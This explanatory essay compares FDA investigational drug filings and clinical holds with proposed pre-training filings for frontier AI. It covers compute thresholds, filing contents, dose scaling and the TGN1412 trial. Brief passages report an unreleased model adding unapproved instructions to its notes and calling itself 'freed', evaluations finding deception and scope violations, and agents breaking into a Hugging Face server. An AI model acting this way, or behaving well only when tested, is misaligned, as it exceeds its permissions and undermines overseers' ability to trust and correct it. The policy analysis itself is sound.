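# Investigational new drug applications and clinical holds as models for approving AI training runs

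## What an investigational new drug application and a training run are

An investigational new drug application, or IND, is the file a drug developer must submit to the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing an unapproved drug in people. The developer then waits thirty days before starting the trial. The FDA can issue a clinical hold to block the trial during that time or suspend it at any later point.

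A training run is the long computation through which a company turns data into an AI model. The largest runs occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Some researchers and legislators want companies to notify a regulator before such a run, submit a safety plan, and accept that the regulator may stop it, roughly as drug developers do when they file an investigational new drug application (IND) before a first human trial. The FDA reviews an IND years before it decides whether the drug may be sold, and most of the public argument about an "FDA for AI" concerns that later decision.

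### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before a company gives a new drug to a person, it has to find out which doses do harm. Companies have mostly done this by giving animals rising doses and looking for damage, so the FDA's regulations long used the phrase "animal tests". In September 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a rule that replaces the phrase with "nonclinical tests", to make clear that work on human cells or in computer models can also count where the method suits the question. The rule does not change the standard of evidence, and the FDA will withdraw it and start a slower procedure if it receives significant adverse comments.

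The company then writes its IND. According to FDA's *Step 3*, the IND must contain toxicity results, manufacturing information, the protocols (study plans) for the proposed trials and any data from earlier use in people. Whoever files it becomes the sponsor, the party that takes responsibility for the trial, and need not be the firm that discovered the molecule (Carpenter and Ezell 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). The duty to file goes back to the drug amendments of 1962, which Congress passed after the thalidomide disaster. One American company had handed out over two million tablets of the drug, which caused severe birth defects, for "investigational use". The law then left such use mostly unchecked, according to FDA's *A Brief History of the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*.

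Before a trial can begin, both the FDA and an institutional review board must review it. The board, a panel of scientists and non-scientists at a hospital or research institution, looks after the safety and welfare of the people in the study (Meadows, 2006, *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*). Participants must also give informed consent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General principles of the IND submission* (2011), the FDA's main aim in every phase is to protect the subjects' safety and rights, and from phase 2 onwards its reviewers also consider the quality of the science. The decision about whether the blood-pressure pill should be sold comes years later.

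Human testing usually runs through three phases, which may overlap. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* gives the purpose and usual size of each:

- **Phase 1.** The company gives the pill to some 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and watches them closely. It wants to learn how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises.
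- **Phase 2.** Up to several hundred patients who actually have high blood pressure take part. The company looks for a first good sign that the drug works, and for its common short-term side effects.
- **Phase 3.** Several hundred to several thousand patients take part, for one to four years by the FDA guide's estimate. These trials show whether the benefit outweighs the risk, and they have the best chance of catching a rare side effect that a smaller trial would miss.

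Each phase exposes more people to the drug, based on results from the smaller phase before it. According to the same guide, about 70 per cent of drugs in phase 1 move on to the next stage, as do 33 per cent of those in phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent of those in phase 3. Together, these rates imply that only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get past phase 3.

If the blood-pressure pill is among them, the sponsor applies for marketing approval. According to Clarke's *50 Years*, before 1962 a company could sell a drug sixty days after filing unless the FDA objected. Since then, the FDA has had to approve each new drug before it can be sold, based on evidence from well-controlled studies that it is both safe and effective.

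The thirty-day wait is only a small part of the burden of the early stage. Mikhail, in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, complains that sponsors who fear a hold routinely send in more data than the agency needs, and that phase 1 trials which may take up to two years in the United States finish in nine months in China. Mikhail heads the FDA's centre for biologics (such as vaccines and gene therapies) and wrote in August 2026 to promote a reform, so he makes the comparison as an advocate. Much of the delay he describes also comes from ethics review, hospital contracts and enrolment, after the FDA has finished. The FDA (2026) opened the resulting pilot programme to applicants in September. Sponsors in it will work with an outside research institution and submit the IND in pieces, but the thirty-day review stays.

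### From pre-training to release

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, starts with pre-training. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with random values. The developer feeds in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training software scores each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. A probability of one quarter scores 1.39, one half scores 0.69, and certainty scores zero. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average score, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting the next token well requires a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and programming skill, and the parameters come to encode all of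 these.

Chips fail during a computation of this length, so the developer periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint. Engineers can resume from the last checkpoint after a breakdown, go back to an earlier one if training has gone wrong, or test one while the run continues.

The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

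total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For example, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about twelve days. Regulators are interested in FLOP because a developer can calculate it before the run starts, whereas nobody can calculate the finished model's capabilities in the same way.

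Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and reinforcement learning then trains it to do tasks. The developer sets tasks that software or another model can score, has the model try each one many times, and adjusts its parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The tasks may include tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so the model's actions can have effects beyond the text it writes. The model can also go wrong in new ways. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* describes a case from a September 2026 report by OpenAI. During training, an unreleased model sometimes added unapproved instructions to notes summarising its work, and one note described the model as "freed" and answerable to no one. OpenAI called the behaviour extremely rare.

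Developers find such things partly through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. To test capability, a tester might give the model a hundred hacking puzzles and count how many it solves. To test behaviour, the tester might give it a task, along with access to something the instructions don't mention, and see whether it uses that access. Evaluations of the same OpenAI model found deception and "scope violations", and the company postponed the release. Like a clinical trial, an evaluation gives someone a reason to continue or stop. But a drug is the same molecule in phase 3 as in phase 1, whereas a model changes as training continues. A clean result therefore applies only to the checkpoint tested, with the tools and prompts the testers used.

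Before the public sees the model, the developer's own staff usually use it to write code and help with research, a stage called internal use. Release comes last, when the company either offers the model through a product it runs on its own computers or publishes the parameters for anyone to download.

### Notice before training, and the "FDA for AI"

The IND idea applies to this sequence roughly as follows. A developer that plans a run above a certain size notifies a regulator and submits a plan describing the expected risks and how the company will address them. The regulator may object before the run begins or order it stopped partway through with a training hold, the counterpart of the clinical hold.

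People who ask for an "FDA for AI" usually want approval to be required before a system is released, rather than before it is trained. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he wanted an FDA-like regime that "evaluates large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit", as quoted by Carpenter and Ezell. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar case on a podcast in October 2026. He said a company must convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* likewise interprets him as asking for an external judgement before powerful systems reach the public. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, used "FDA for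 AI" in May 2026 to describe the Trump administration's reported plans to vet frontier models before public release.

Carpenter and Ezell call the wider family approval regulation. They define it as a regime in which a firm must run tests before it goes on to some further activity, and the regulator uses the test data to decide whether to allow that activity. Under this definition, the veto need not come at the point of sale. Some of the proposals they survey would license the development of models, and others their deployment or the running of large data centres. They also complain that the comparison with the FDA has mostly relied on "vague metaphors". The comparison is ambiguous because the FDA makes two different decisions. It reviews an IND to decide whether an experiment is tolerable for the people in it, and a marketing application to decide whether a product does more good than harm.

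The difference matters for AI because a lot can go wrong before a model is released. According to Financial Express, Hinton worries in particular that AI will help researchers build better AI at a rising pace, and a model can do that inside the company that trained it without ever being sold. According to the same article, a group of agents (models that act on their own over many steps) working on a task for OpenAI broke into a server of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were not serving customers, so a licence to sell would not cover their work. A rule about training might, if it also covered what developers do with a model while they build and test it.

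The objections to drug-style approval also apply differently at the earlier stage. Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a hostile account of the hearing at which Marcus spoke, blames the FDA for the 12 to 15 years that a drug takes to get from the laboratory to the patient, and argues that slow approvals cause more deaths than hasty ones. But that figure includes the trials. Carpenter and Ezell find the main cost of such regimes in the experiments that the regulator demands, not in its decision, so a plain notice with a short wait should cost far less than Hinton's billion dollars, though Mikhail's over-anxious sponsors show that it would still cost something. At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a practical point in favour of regulation: very few companies can afford to train the largest models, so a regulator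 would have few to watch. Marcus saw a danger that these few rich firms might capture their regulator and use its rules to keep smaller rivals out.

An IND is also less suited to addressing public harm than it looks, because it protects identifiable people who have agreed to take part in a trial. A training run has no volunteers, and anyone it endangers has probably never heard of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which drew on a literature review and interviews with 20 experts, judged that general-purpose models may pose public risks at least as great as those of the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. If so, the absence of consent is a reason for more caution at the training stage.

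As of late 2026, no US federal statute requires a developer to file a safety plan or wait for a regulator before it begins a training run. The European Union's AI Act does not require permission either, but a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Article 55, which Libnanews' *AI* summarises, requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

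## Which activity should require a filing

Drug law requires a filing from anyone who wants an exemption from a ban. Under section 505(a) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *New drugs*, nobody may send a new drug into interstate commerce unless the FDA has approved an application for it. On its own, this ban would make most drug research impossible, since a company has to ship an unapproved drug to doctors in several states to learn whether it deserves approval. Section 505(i) therefore tells the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who acts through the FDA, to exempt drugs meant solely for investigation by qualified experts, and allows the Secretary to attach conditions. An IND is a claim to that exemption. *Investigational New Drug Application*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), still gives "Notice of Claimed Investigational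 Exemption for a New Drug" as another name for it.

The ban concerns shipping, but in practice the duty to file starts with the first human dose. According to the FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, the agency's role begins when a sponsor that has screened a molecule in animals wants to test it in people, and the molecule's legal status changes at that point. One volunteer is enough, because the regulations define a clinical investigation as any experiment that involves a drug and at least one human subject. A laboratory can make ten thousand compounds and test the best of them in rats without an IND. The eCFR's *Applicability* exempts drugs intended only for test tubes or laboratory animals, as long as the shipper follows separate rules for such material. A study of an approved drug already on the market is also exempt if, among other conditions, it avoids any dose, route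 or patient group that would significantly raise the risk.

AI training is not banned, so developers have nothing to seek exemption from. *Certified Safe*, a proposal for approving frontier models, noted in August 2024 that any firm in the United States could train a model of any size at any time, and that remains the case. A legislature that wanted to copy the IND could either ban training above some size and exempt developers who file, or leave training lawful and require developers to file. If a developer filed late or filed something false, the first design would void the exemption and make the run itself unlawful, while under the second the developer would have broken only the filing requirement and could carry on training.

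The FDA also has leverage over sponsors that a training regulator would lack, because a sponsor that files a careless IND will meet the same agency again when it asks for marketing approval. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a company with a stream of new molecules has strong reasons to behave well in front of its regulator. An American AI developer faces no later approval decision, so a training rule on its own would need penalties large enough to matter to a very rich company.

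### What counts as a first dose

The first dose is a good trigger for a filing because it is the earliest moment at which the drug can hurt a trial participant, and no sponsor reaches it by accident. In AI, the clearest event and the riskiest event happen at different times.

The start of pre-training is easy to date because a developer reserves thousands of chips well ahead and commits a large budget. But a model that only predicts text cannot act on anyone, so pre-training is closer to making a drug than to giving it to a patient. The main danger at this stage is that someone could steal the checkpoints once the model has become capable.

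Reinforcement learning with tools comes closer to a first dose, because the model now acts. If there is a gap in the training environment's isolation, those actions can affect people outside the developer. Testing a model with tools carries the same risk, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. But it is hard to identify a single first occasion, because developers run many small experiments of this kind on both old and new models, and a "tool" may be a calculator or a browser with internet access. A workable rule would have to depend on what the tool can access.

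*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that internal use can last for weeks or months before a possible release. It also counts a released model as internal use when staff run it with weaker filters or wider access. The company's engineers may understand the risk, but customers who depend on code the model edits probably don't. Internal use also has no obvious first day, because researchers try out checkpoints as they appear and the rest of the company starts using them later.

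Release has a clear date and exposes the most people, but it corresponds to the sale of a drug, which comes years after the IND.

If only risk mattered, the first training with live tools might therefore be the best trigger for a filing, but the start of pre-training would be the clearest. A regulator may be able to use both by borrowing from the drug rules. According to the eCFR, a sponsor may submit one IND for several phases and add new protocols as the research progresses. A developer could likewise open its file before pre-training, then amend it before the model first gets tools and again before staff begin to rely on it. It would still be hard to decide at which of these points the developer must stop and wait.

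### The case for a gate before training, and the case against

Theft is probably the best reason to require a filing before release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails in trials sits on a shelf, with little risk that anyone will seize it and use it for something else. But a copy of a failed or unreleased model's parameters works as well as the original, and little besides intellectual property law and computer security keeps other people from using it. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should extend to large training runs, to some kinds of modification after pre-training, or to the operation of the datacentres where companies train and store such models. They leave the question open. Requiring approval only for release does nothing to prevent theft, because a model that a regulator has refused is at least as attractive to a thief as one it has approved.

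*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025), which borrows its models from nuclear regulation, reports that as of 2024 no AI company had reached the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, defences would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies have had two years to improve since then, but a rule requiring proof of adequate security before a run began would still address the risk of theft, which exists from the first capable checkpoint.

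A filing requirement that applied only to release would also miss internal use. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, such as use inside the company, among the five main challenges for any approval regime. Requiring approval only for release may even encourage internal use, because a developer waiting for permission to sell a model can meanwhile have it write code and help design its successor. The longer the review takes, the more attractive this becomes.

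Belfield's own argument is mainly that regulators get information too late. He would prefer them to act on what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training or even after deployment, which he thinks is untenable when the abilities could cause serious harm. Governments used to find out about new models when companies announced them. He proposes that companies first give notice of frontier runs and later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with forecasts of the model's abilities and plans for testing it. In time regulators might have to approve each run beforehand, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The decision about release would remain a separate stage. *Certified Safe*, which is based mainly on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft designs, also separates approval for training from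 approval for release. Its "Training Authorization" would cover the model's details, the timetable, the expected progress in capability and the security measures. During training, the regulator and the company would work out what must be shown about the model before release.

The case for regulating only release begins with the lack of anything to test before pre-training. A drug sponsor files with a finished molecule and results from animals, while an AI developer at that stage has only a design, a dataset and a budget, none of which can be tested for danger. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues that FDA methods carry over best to finished applications, where an examiner can check whether a product is safe and effective for a stated use. The institute expects that listing the possible harms of the underlying model in advance will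 be difficult, perhaps intractable, and thinks that financial regulators' approach to systemic risk may be a better guide there. It also attributes most of the FDA's power to its control over market entry, where companies have the most reason to comply. The institute doesn't claim that a release gate is enough, but its points support that position.

Someone who favors requiring a filing at release could also argue that a national rule on release would cover any model offered to the country's residents, wherever it was trained, while a rule on training would cover only companies and datacentres within the country's jurisdiction. A filing at release would also come early enough for harms that need many users, such as fraud or bad medical advice.

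Before a large run, a developer usually has the previous generation of its models and smaller trial versions of the new one, so the complaint that there is nothing to test is only partly right. Testing these models serves roughly the same purpose as testing a drug in rats. They are imperfect guides, and *Certified Safe* warns of "emergent capabilities", abilities that appear in a larger model without being predicted. It also suggests comparing forecasts with tests on checkpoints to judge how predictable a run is, which is more a reason to monitor the run than to forbid it.

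The AI Now Institute's objection is also strongest against a regulator that tries to weigh a model's benefits against all its harms. An IND reviewer answers a narrower question about the precautions for a particular experiment. A training reviewer could ask whether the developer secures its checkpoints, whether the training environment is connected to outside systems, and who will test the model during training. None of this requires a complete list of harms. The power to block sales works only on a company that wants to sell soon. A developer that gains more by using a model for its own research loses little from a ban on selling it.

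The two gates therefore address different dangers, and a country could reasonably want both. The early gate is weakest when its supporters expect the regulator to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

Belfield adds that the early gate would take companies little extra work, because they already assess risk when they plan a long and expensive run and could share that assessment. This seems fair for a notice but less convincing for preapproval, where a company may have to keep its schedule open until the regulator decides.

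### Carpenter and Ezell's conditions

A regulator might be unable to run such a gate even if the arguments for it are sound. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that have allowed approval regulation to work for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They mostly discuss approving models, and a training run meets some of the conditions better than a model does and others less well.

**An identifiable product.** Drug regulation applies to the molecule more than to the firm, and Congress and the FDA helped to make the molecule the regulated unit by defining terms such as "investigational new drug". Because the molecule stays the same, the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. A model changes with further training, and software that lets it plan and use tools can alter its risk without changing its parameters. Nobody has settled when a modified model becomes a new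 one. A training run is easier to identify than a model, at least when a developer builds the model in one long effort, because the run has a start date, a location and a budget.

**Identifiable firms.** Frontier AI mostly meets this condition for now. Carpenter and Ezell accept that the makers of the large models are well known, and Belfield thinks governance could concentrate on five to ten companies worldwide. But cheaper methods may let smaller organisations enter the field, and these are less likely to have the staff for detailed reporting. Carpenter and Ezell also note that the company that deploys a model often didn't make it and knows much less about it. A training rule avoids this difficulty because the maker would file.

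**Tests that measure risk.** A training run fails this condition more clearly than the others, partly because there is no model to test when the run starts. Drug reviewers know to look for harms such as liver damage, which researchers have studied for decades. They can estimate how likely it is and what it may lead to, and a trial produces enough cases for ordinary statistics. Carpenter and Ezell are unsure whether anyone can foresee all the harms from AI or assign probabilities to them. They compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, to the financial stress tests that regulators ran before 2008, which never included a large enough fall in house prices. They also mention the worry that training may teach an advanced model to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

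**Observable testing and development.** It is hard to run a secret drug trial, because hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all take part, and hard to sell an unlicensed medicine when insurers won't pay for it. Even so, companies don't always do what they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Far fewer outsiders watch AI developers. For comparison, American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Many AI developers also hesitate to share information about their models, and they document them unevenly. AI development is easier to see than testing, because a very large training run needs a very large datacentre, whose operator would probably notice.

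**Enforceability.** A regulator needs some way to catch and punish people who skip the procedure, including those who move abroad. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI, along with the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet, though they insist that this could change. Those conditions are what a regulator needs to make decisions based on test data. A regulator that receives notices and checks security arrangements needs much less. It has to know who is training and when, and for frontier runs that requirement is fairly close to being met. To refuse or stop a run, it would also need the missing science of risk.

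Their account of drug regulation also gives some support to starting small. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the government inspect and remove medicines after sale but gave it no veto over therapeutic drugs, and a general review before sale came only in the 1930s. They suggest that regulators may learn from lighter AI rules how to write better ones. But they acknowledge that the worst outcomes may be hard to recover from, so regulators can't wait to learn from them.

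### Compute, cost, revenue and capability

A rule that applied to every training run would cover student projects, so legislators need a threshold. The usual choice is total FLOP, which Belfield treats as a proxy for capability because more compute has tended to produce more capable models.

| Trigger | When the developer knows the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Before the run, by calculation | Takes in models far behind the frontier |
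| 10²⁶ FLOP | Before the run, by calculation | Misses smaller models that are nonetheless capable |
| Training cost | Before the run, roughly | Depends on chip prices and accounting |
| Company revenue | Before the run, from last year's accounts | Misses a well-funded start-up with few sales |
| Expected capability | Only as a forecast | Depends on the developer's own judgement |

An example shows what the compute figures mean in practice. Take 100,000 chips of the type Nvidia calls the H100. Each has a peak of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The chips lose much of that while they exchange data or wait for it, so about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of the peak, is a reasonable assumption. Then:

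100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

If the chips ran at only 30 per cent of their peak speed, the run would take about 39 days. Newer chips that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish it in under 12. The original 100,000 chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in less than three days.

The two lines cover very different sets of models. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the lower line covers models as large as one that is now more than three years old. The higher line excluded GPT-4 and, according to *Certified Safe*, every other model trained before August 2024. But *Certified Safe* also estimated that training compute was growing more than fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would grow at least 16-fold in two years and pass 10²⁶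 FLOP.

Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. Progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it instead. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that required 10²⁶ FLOP would then require 1.25 × 10²⁵ three years later, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it, let alone a rising one. The right direction depends on what the filing is for. A rule meant to catch surprises should follow the frontier upwards, because frontier models are the ones that do things no earlier model has done. A rule meant to catch a known danger, such as detailed help with a biological weapon, would have to come down as the compute needed to produce that help fell.

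The threshold could instead be set in dollars. The 29-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed price of two dollars an hour. As chips become cheaper, a fixed sum buys more computation, so a dollar threshold would allow larger runs without being amended. But applying it requires deciding whether salaries and failed experiments count, and what to charge for chips that the company already owns or gets at a discount from an investor. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a cost threshold of $100 million with a computation threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

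Revenue is easy to check, but it describes the company, not the training run. A filing rule based on revenue alone would cover a high-revenue retailer training a small model and miss a lab that had raised billions but sold nothing. Revenue works better as a way to spare small firms from some requirements. California's SB 53, for example, applies its heavier duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

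Expected capability is regulators' real concern, but it makes a poor trigger because a developer that would rather not file has an incentive to forecast low. It is more useful after the filing has begun. Under the drug rules, any human dose triggers an IND, however mild the drug, and the amount of information required then depends on the drug's novelty, earlier studies, and the known or suspected risks. An AI rule could likewise use compute to determine who files and the forecast to determine how much they must submit.

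### How a model can stay under the line

A developer can stay under a compute threshold without trying to evade it, because a threshold works best when a company trains one model from start to finish in one run.

A company could train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, release it, and six months later resume from the saved checkpoint with another 6 × 10²⁵. The model's total training would then be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though neither run reached the 10²⁶ threshold. A company could also split a single run this way to avoid filing. Counting all the training in a model's ancestry would close this gap, but it would put every descendant of a large model above the threshold, however small the change, so the regulator would need another rule for when extra training requires a fresh filing. The IND exemption for marketed drugs offers one, since it doesn't cover studies that significantly raise the risk. A similar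 rule for AI would require a filing when new training significantly raises the model's risk. This is sensible, but it requires a judgement that the FLOP threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a student with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European line. If the same company made both models, its filing for the teacher could cover the student. If a rival collected the outputs through a public product, its student might come close to the teacher's ability without needing a filing. A rule could count the compute used to generate the training data, but the rival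 may not know how much that was.

When a developer uses heavy reinforcement learning, the compute total for a model depends on which operations the regulator counts. A developer might pre-train a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then have it produce another 15 trillion tokens of attempts at tasks and train it on all of them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the attempts take 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training on them takes another 4.5 × 10²⁵. A regulator that counts only pre-training gets 4.5 × 10²⁵, and one that adds the training on attempts gets 9 × 10²⁵. Only a regulator that also counts producing the attempts gets 1.05 × 10²⁶ and receives a filing. A statute therefore has to specify which operations count.

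Counting compute more accurately would still leave a gap, because the danger of this stage depends less on how much compute it uses than on what the model is connected to. A short run of reinforcement learning with a live internet connection can do harm that months of text prediction can't. A compute threshold is therefore least reliable at the stage that most resembles the first dose of a new drug. For that stage, a legislature might do better to require an amended filing when a developer first connects an already covered model to systems the developer doesn't control, whatever the FLOP total. The developer would know the date because its staff have to open the connection, though a faulty sandbox can also let a model connect by accident.

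## What the filing must contain

For drugs, section 312.23 of the FDA's regulations lists what a sponsor must put in an IND, and in what order. The regulations make the research plan and the protocols for particular studies the central focus of the file. Most of the rest gives the reviewer reasons to think the plan is safe enough to try. Sponsors have considerable discretion over how much to write in each part.

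### The parts of an IND and their AI counterparts

The filing opens with a signed form in which the sponsor promises not to start the trials before the IND takes effect. The sponsor also names the person who will monitor the trials and the person who will review safety information as it comes in, so the FDA knows whom to contact if something goes wrong.

The general investigational plan covers the coming year. The sponsor explains why it wants to test the drug, which conditions it hopes to treat, what kinds of trial it will run and roughly how many people will take part. It also has to mention any especially serious risk it expects based on the animal results. The reviewer needs the plan because a single small dose raises different concerns if the sponsor means to follow it with six months of daily use.

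The investigator's brochure is for the doctors who run the trial, who may never have given the drug before. It summarises what the drug has done in animals and people, how the body handles it, and which side effects to watch for.

The protocols describe who may and may not take part in each study, what doses the doctors will give and what they will measure. A phase 1 protocol can be little more than an outline, because the sponsor expects to adjust it as results come in. But the sponsor must still set out in detail whatever is critical to safety, such as checks on vital signs and blood chemistry.

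Manufacturing data show whether the capsule contains what the sponsor claims and whether the next batch will be the same. Doctors learn very little about a drug from a trial if an impurity caused the side effects.

The pharmacology and toxicology section must give the laboratory and animal results from which the sponsor concluded that the trial is "reasonably safe". It must also identify the people who drew that conclusion and state their qualifications. The FDA then checks the sponsor's reasoning.

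In the section on previous human experience, the sponsor reports what happened to anyone who has already taken the drug, including people abroad. If another country has withdrawn it for safety reasons, the sponsor must say where and why.

A developer could answer the same questions in a filing for a training run. The right-hand column below combines items from Belfield, *Certified Safe* and OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It also includes a few items that follow from the drug list.

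| Question for the reviewer | Where an IND answers it | What a training file would hold |
|---|---|---|
| What does the applicant intend to do, and why? | General investigational plan | Purpose and size of the run: expected FLOP, dates, stages |
| Why does the applicant think it safe to start? | Pharmacology and toxicology | Capability forecast, with results from smaller runs and earlier models |
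| What will the applicant measure? | Protocols: observations and tests | Evaluation plan |
| What limits the exposure? | Protocols: doses, duration, who may take part | Containment: sandboxes, network access, permitted tools |
| Is the material what the applicant claims? | Manufacturing data | Quality of the training data and tasks; security of the weights (the model's parameters) |
| How would anyone notice harm early? | Protocols: vital signs, blood tests | Monitoring of the model's actions |
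| When must the work stop? | Protocols: maximum dose, when to withdraw a volunteer | Conditions for stopping, and who can order a stop |
| What has happened so far? | Previous human experience | Incidents with the developer's earlier models |
| What do the people doing the work need to know? | Investigator's brochure | Briefing for researchers, outside testers and the datacentre operator |
| Who answers for it? | Cover form, investigators' qualifications | Responsible staff, by name |

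The manufacturing row fits AI least well. Drug regulators care about purity, and the closest equivalent in AI is the quality of the training tasks, because a badly scored task can teach a model to cheat. Security of the weights has no good place in a drug file because, as Carpenter and Ezell noted, hardly anyone wants to steal a failed drug.

Developers have already written some of what the row on stopping asks for. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development if the company's precautions fell short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches "Critical", the most serious of its capability levels, whether or not the company plans a release. Companies can rewrite these rules themselves, but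 in a filing the rules would become commitments to a regulator.

The second row matters most. The sponsor's toxicologists have a standard method for converting what they measured in an animal into a dose.

### From rats to a first human dose

FDA's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) describes a five-step method for healthy adult volunteers.

Suppose the company with the blood-pressure pill gives rats several daily doses. A dose of 200 mg per kilogram of body weight harms the rats' livers, but the company finds no harm at 50 mg/kg. The first step is to find the highest dose with no observed harm, here 50 mg/kg, which is called the "no observed adverse effect level".

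The second step converts that dose into a human one. Small animals generally clear drugs faster for their weight than large ones do, so a rat can tolerate more per kilogram than a person. The FDA corrects for this with body surface area. For each species it divides a typical weight by a typical surface area. A 0.15 kg rat has about 0.025 square metres of surface, which gives a factor of 6, and a 60 kg adult has about 1.62 square metres, which gives 37. Then:

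50 mg/kg × 6 ÷ 37 ≈ 8 mg/kg

That is the human equivalent dose. Someone who scaled by weight alone would have put it at 50 mg/kg, about six times too high.

The third step applies if the company has tested more than one species. By default, the FDA uses the result from the most sensitive one. If dogs (whose factor is 20) had tolerated only 10 mg/kg, the calculation would give 10 × 20 ÷ 37, or about 5.4 mg/kg, and the dogs' lower figure would replace the rats'.

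The fourth step applies a safety factor, normally at least 10, in case people are more sensitive than the animals. With the rat figure:

8 mg/kg ÷ 10 = 0.8 mg/kg, or about 48 mg for a 60 kg adult.

The FDA advises a larger safety factor when, for example, the harm in animals was irreversible or came without warning signs, the drug acts on a new kind of target, or the animals are poor models for people. Finally, the company compares the resulting dose with the dose at which it expects the drug to start working. If the drug is expected to work at a lower dose, the company may have reason to start lower too.

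The calculation is crude and assumes that the animals react to the drug as people do, but it is useful in a filing because another toxicologist can check every line of it.

### TGN1412

In March 2006 a German company, TeGenero, gave the antibody TGN1412 to people for the first time. The trial took place at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London, so TeGenero had filed with the British regulator, not the FDA, and the regulator had approved the trial. The antibody bound to CD28, a receptor on T cells (a type of white blood cell), and switched the cells on without the second signal they usually need. TeGenero hoped to use it to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis.

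TeGenero had tested the antibody on macaque monkeys, whose CD28 receptor matches the human one where TGN1412 binds. The monkeys received 50 mg/kg a week for four weeks without serious harm. The FDA's dose conversion factors are 12 for these monkeys and 37 for humans, so the human equivalent dose was 50 × 12 ÷ 37, or about 16 mg/kg. A safety factor of 10 would have given a starting dose of 1.6 mg/kg. The company chose a much lower dose, 0.1 mg/kg, which was one five-hundredth of what the monkeys had tolerated.

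Six healthy men received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so most of the men had already received theirs when the first fell ill. Within about 90 minutes all six had headaches, nausea and fever, and their T cells were releasing large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. Within a day they were in intensive care with several organs failing. All six survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

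Investigators found no fault in the batch or in how staff had given it. Later research traced the difference between the volunteers and the monkeys to one type of memory T cell, which carries CD28 in people but has lost it in macaques. The cells that caused the reaction in the volunteers therefore could not react in the monkeys. Standard tests on human blood cells had also missed the problem, but researchers later reproduced the reaction by fixing the antibody to the surface of the dish instead of leaving it dissolved.

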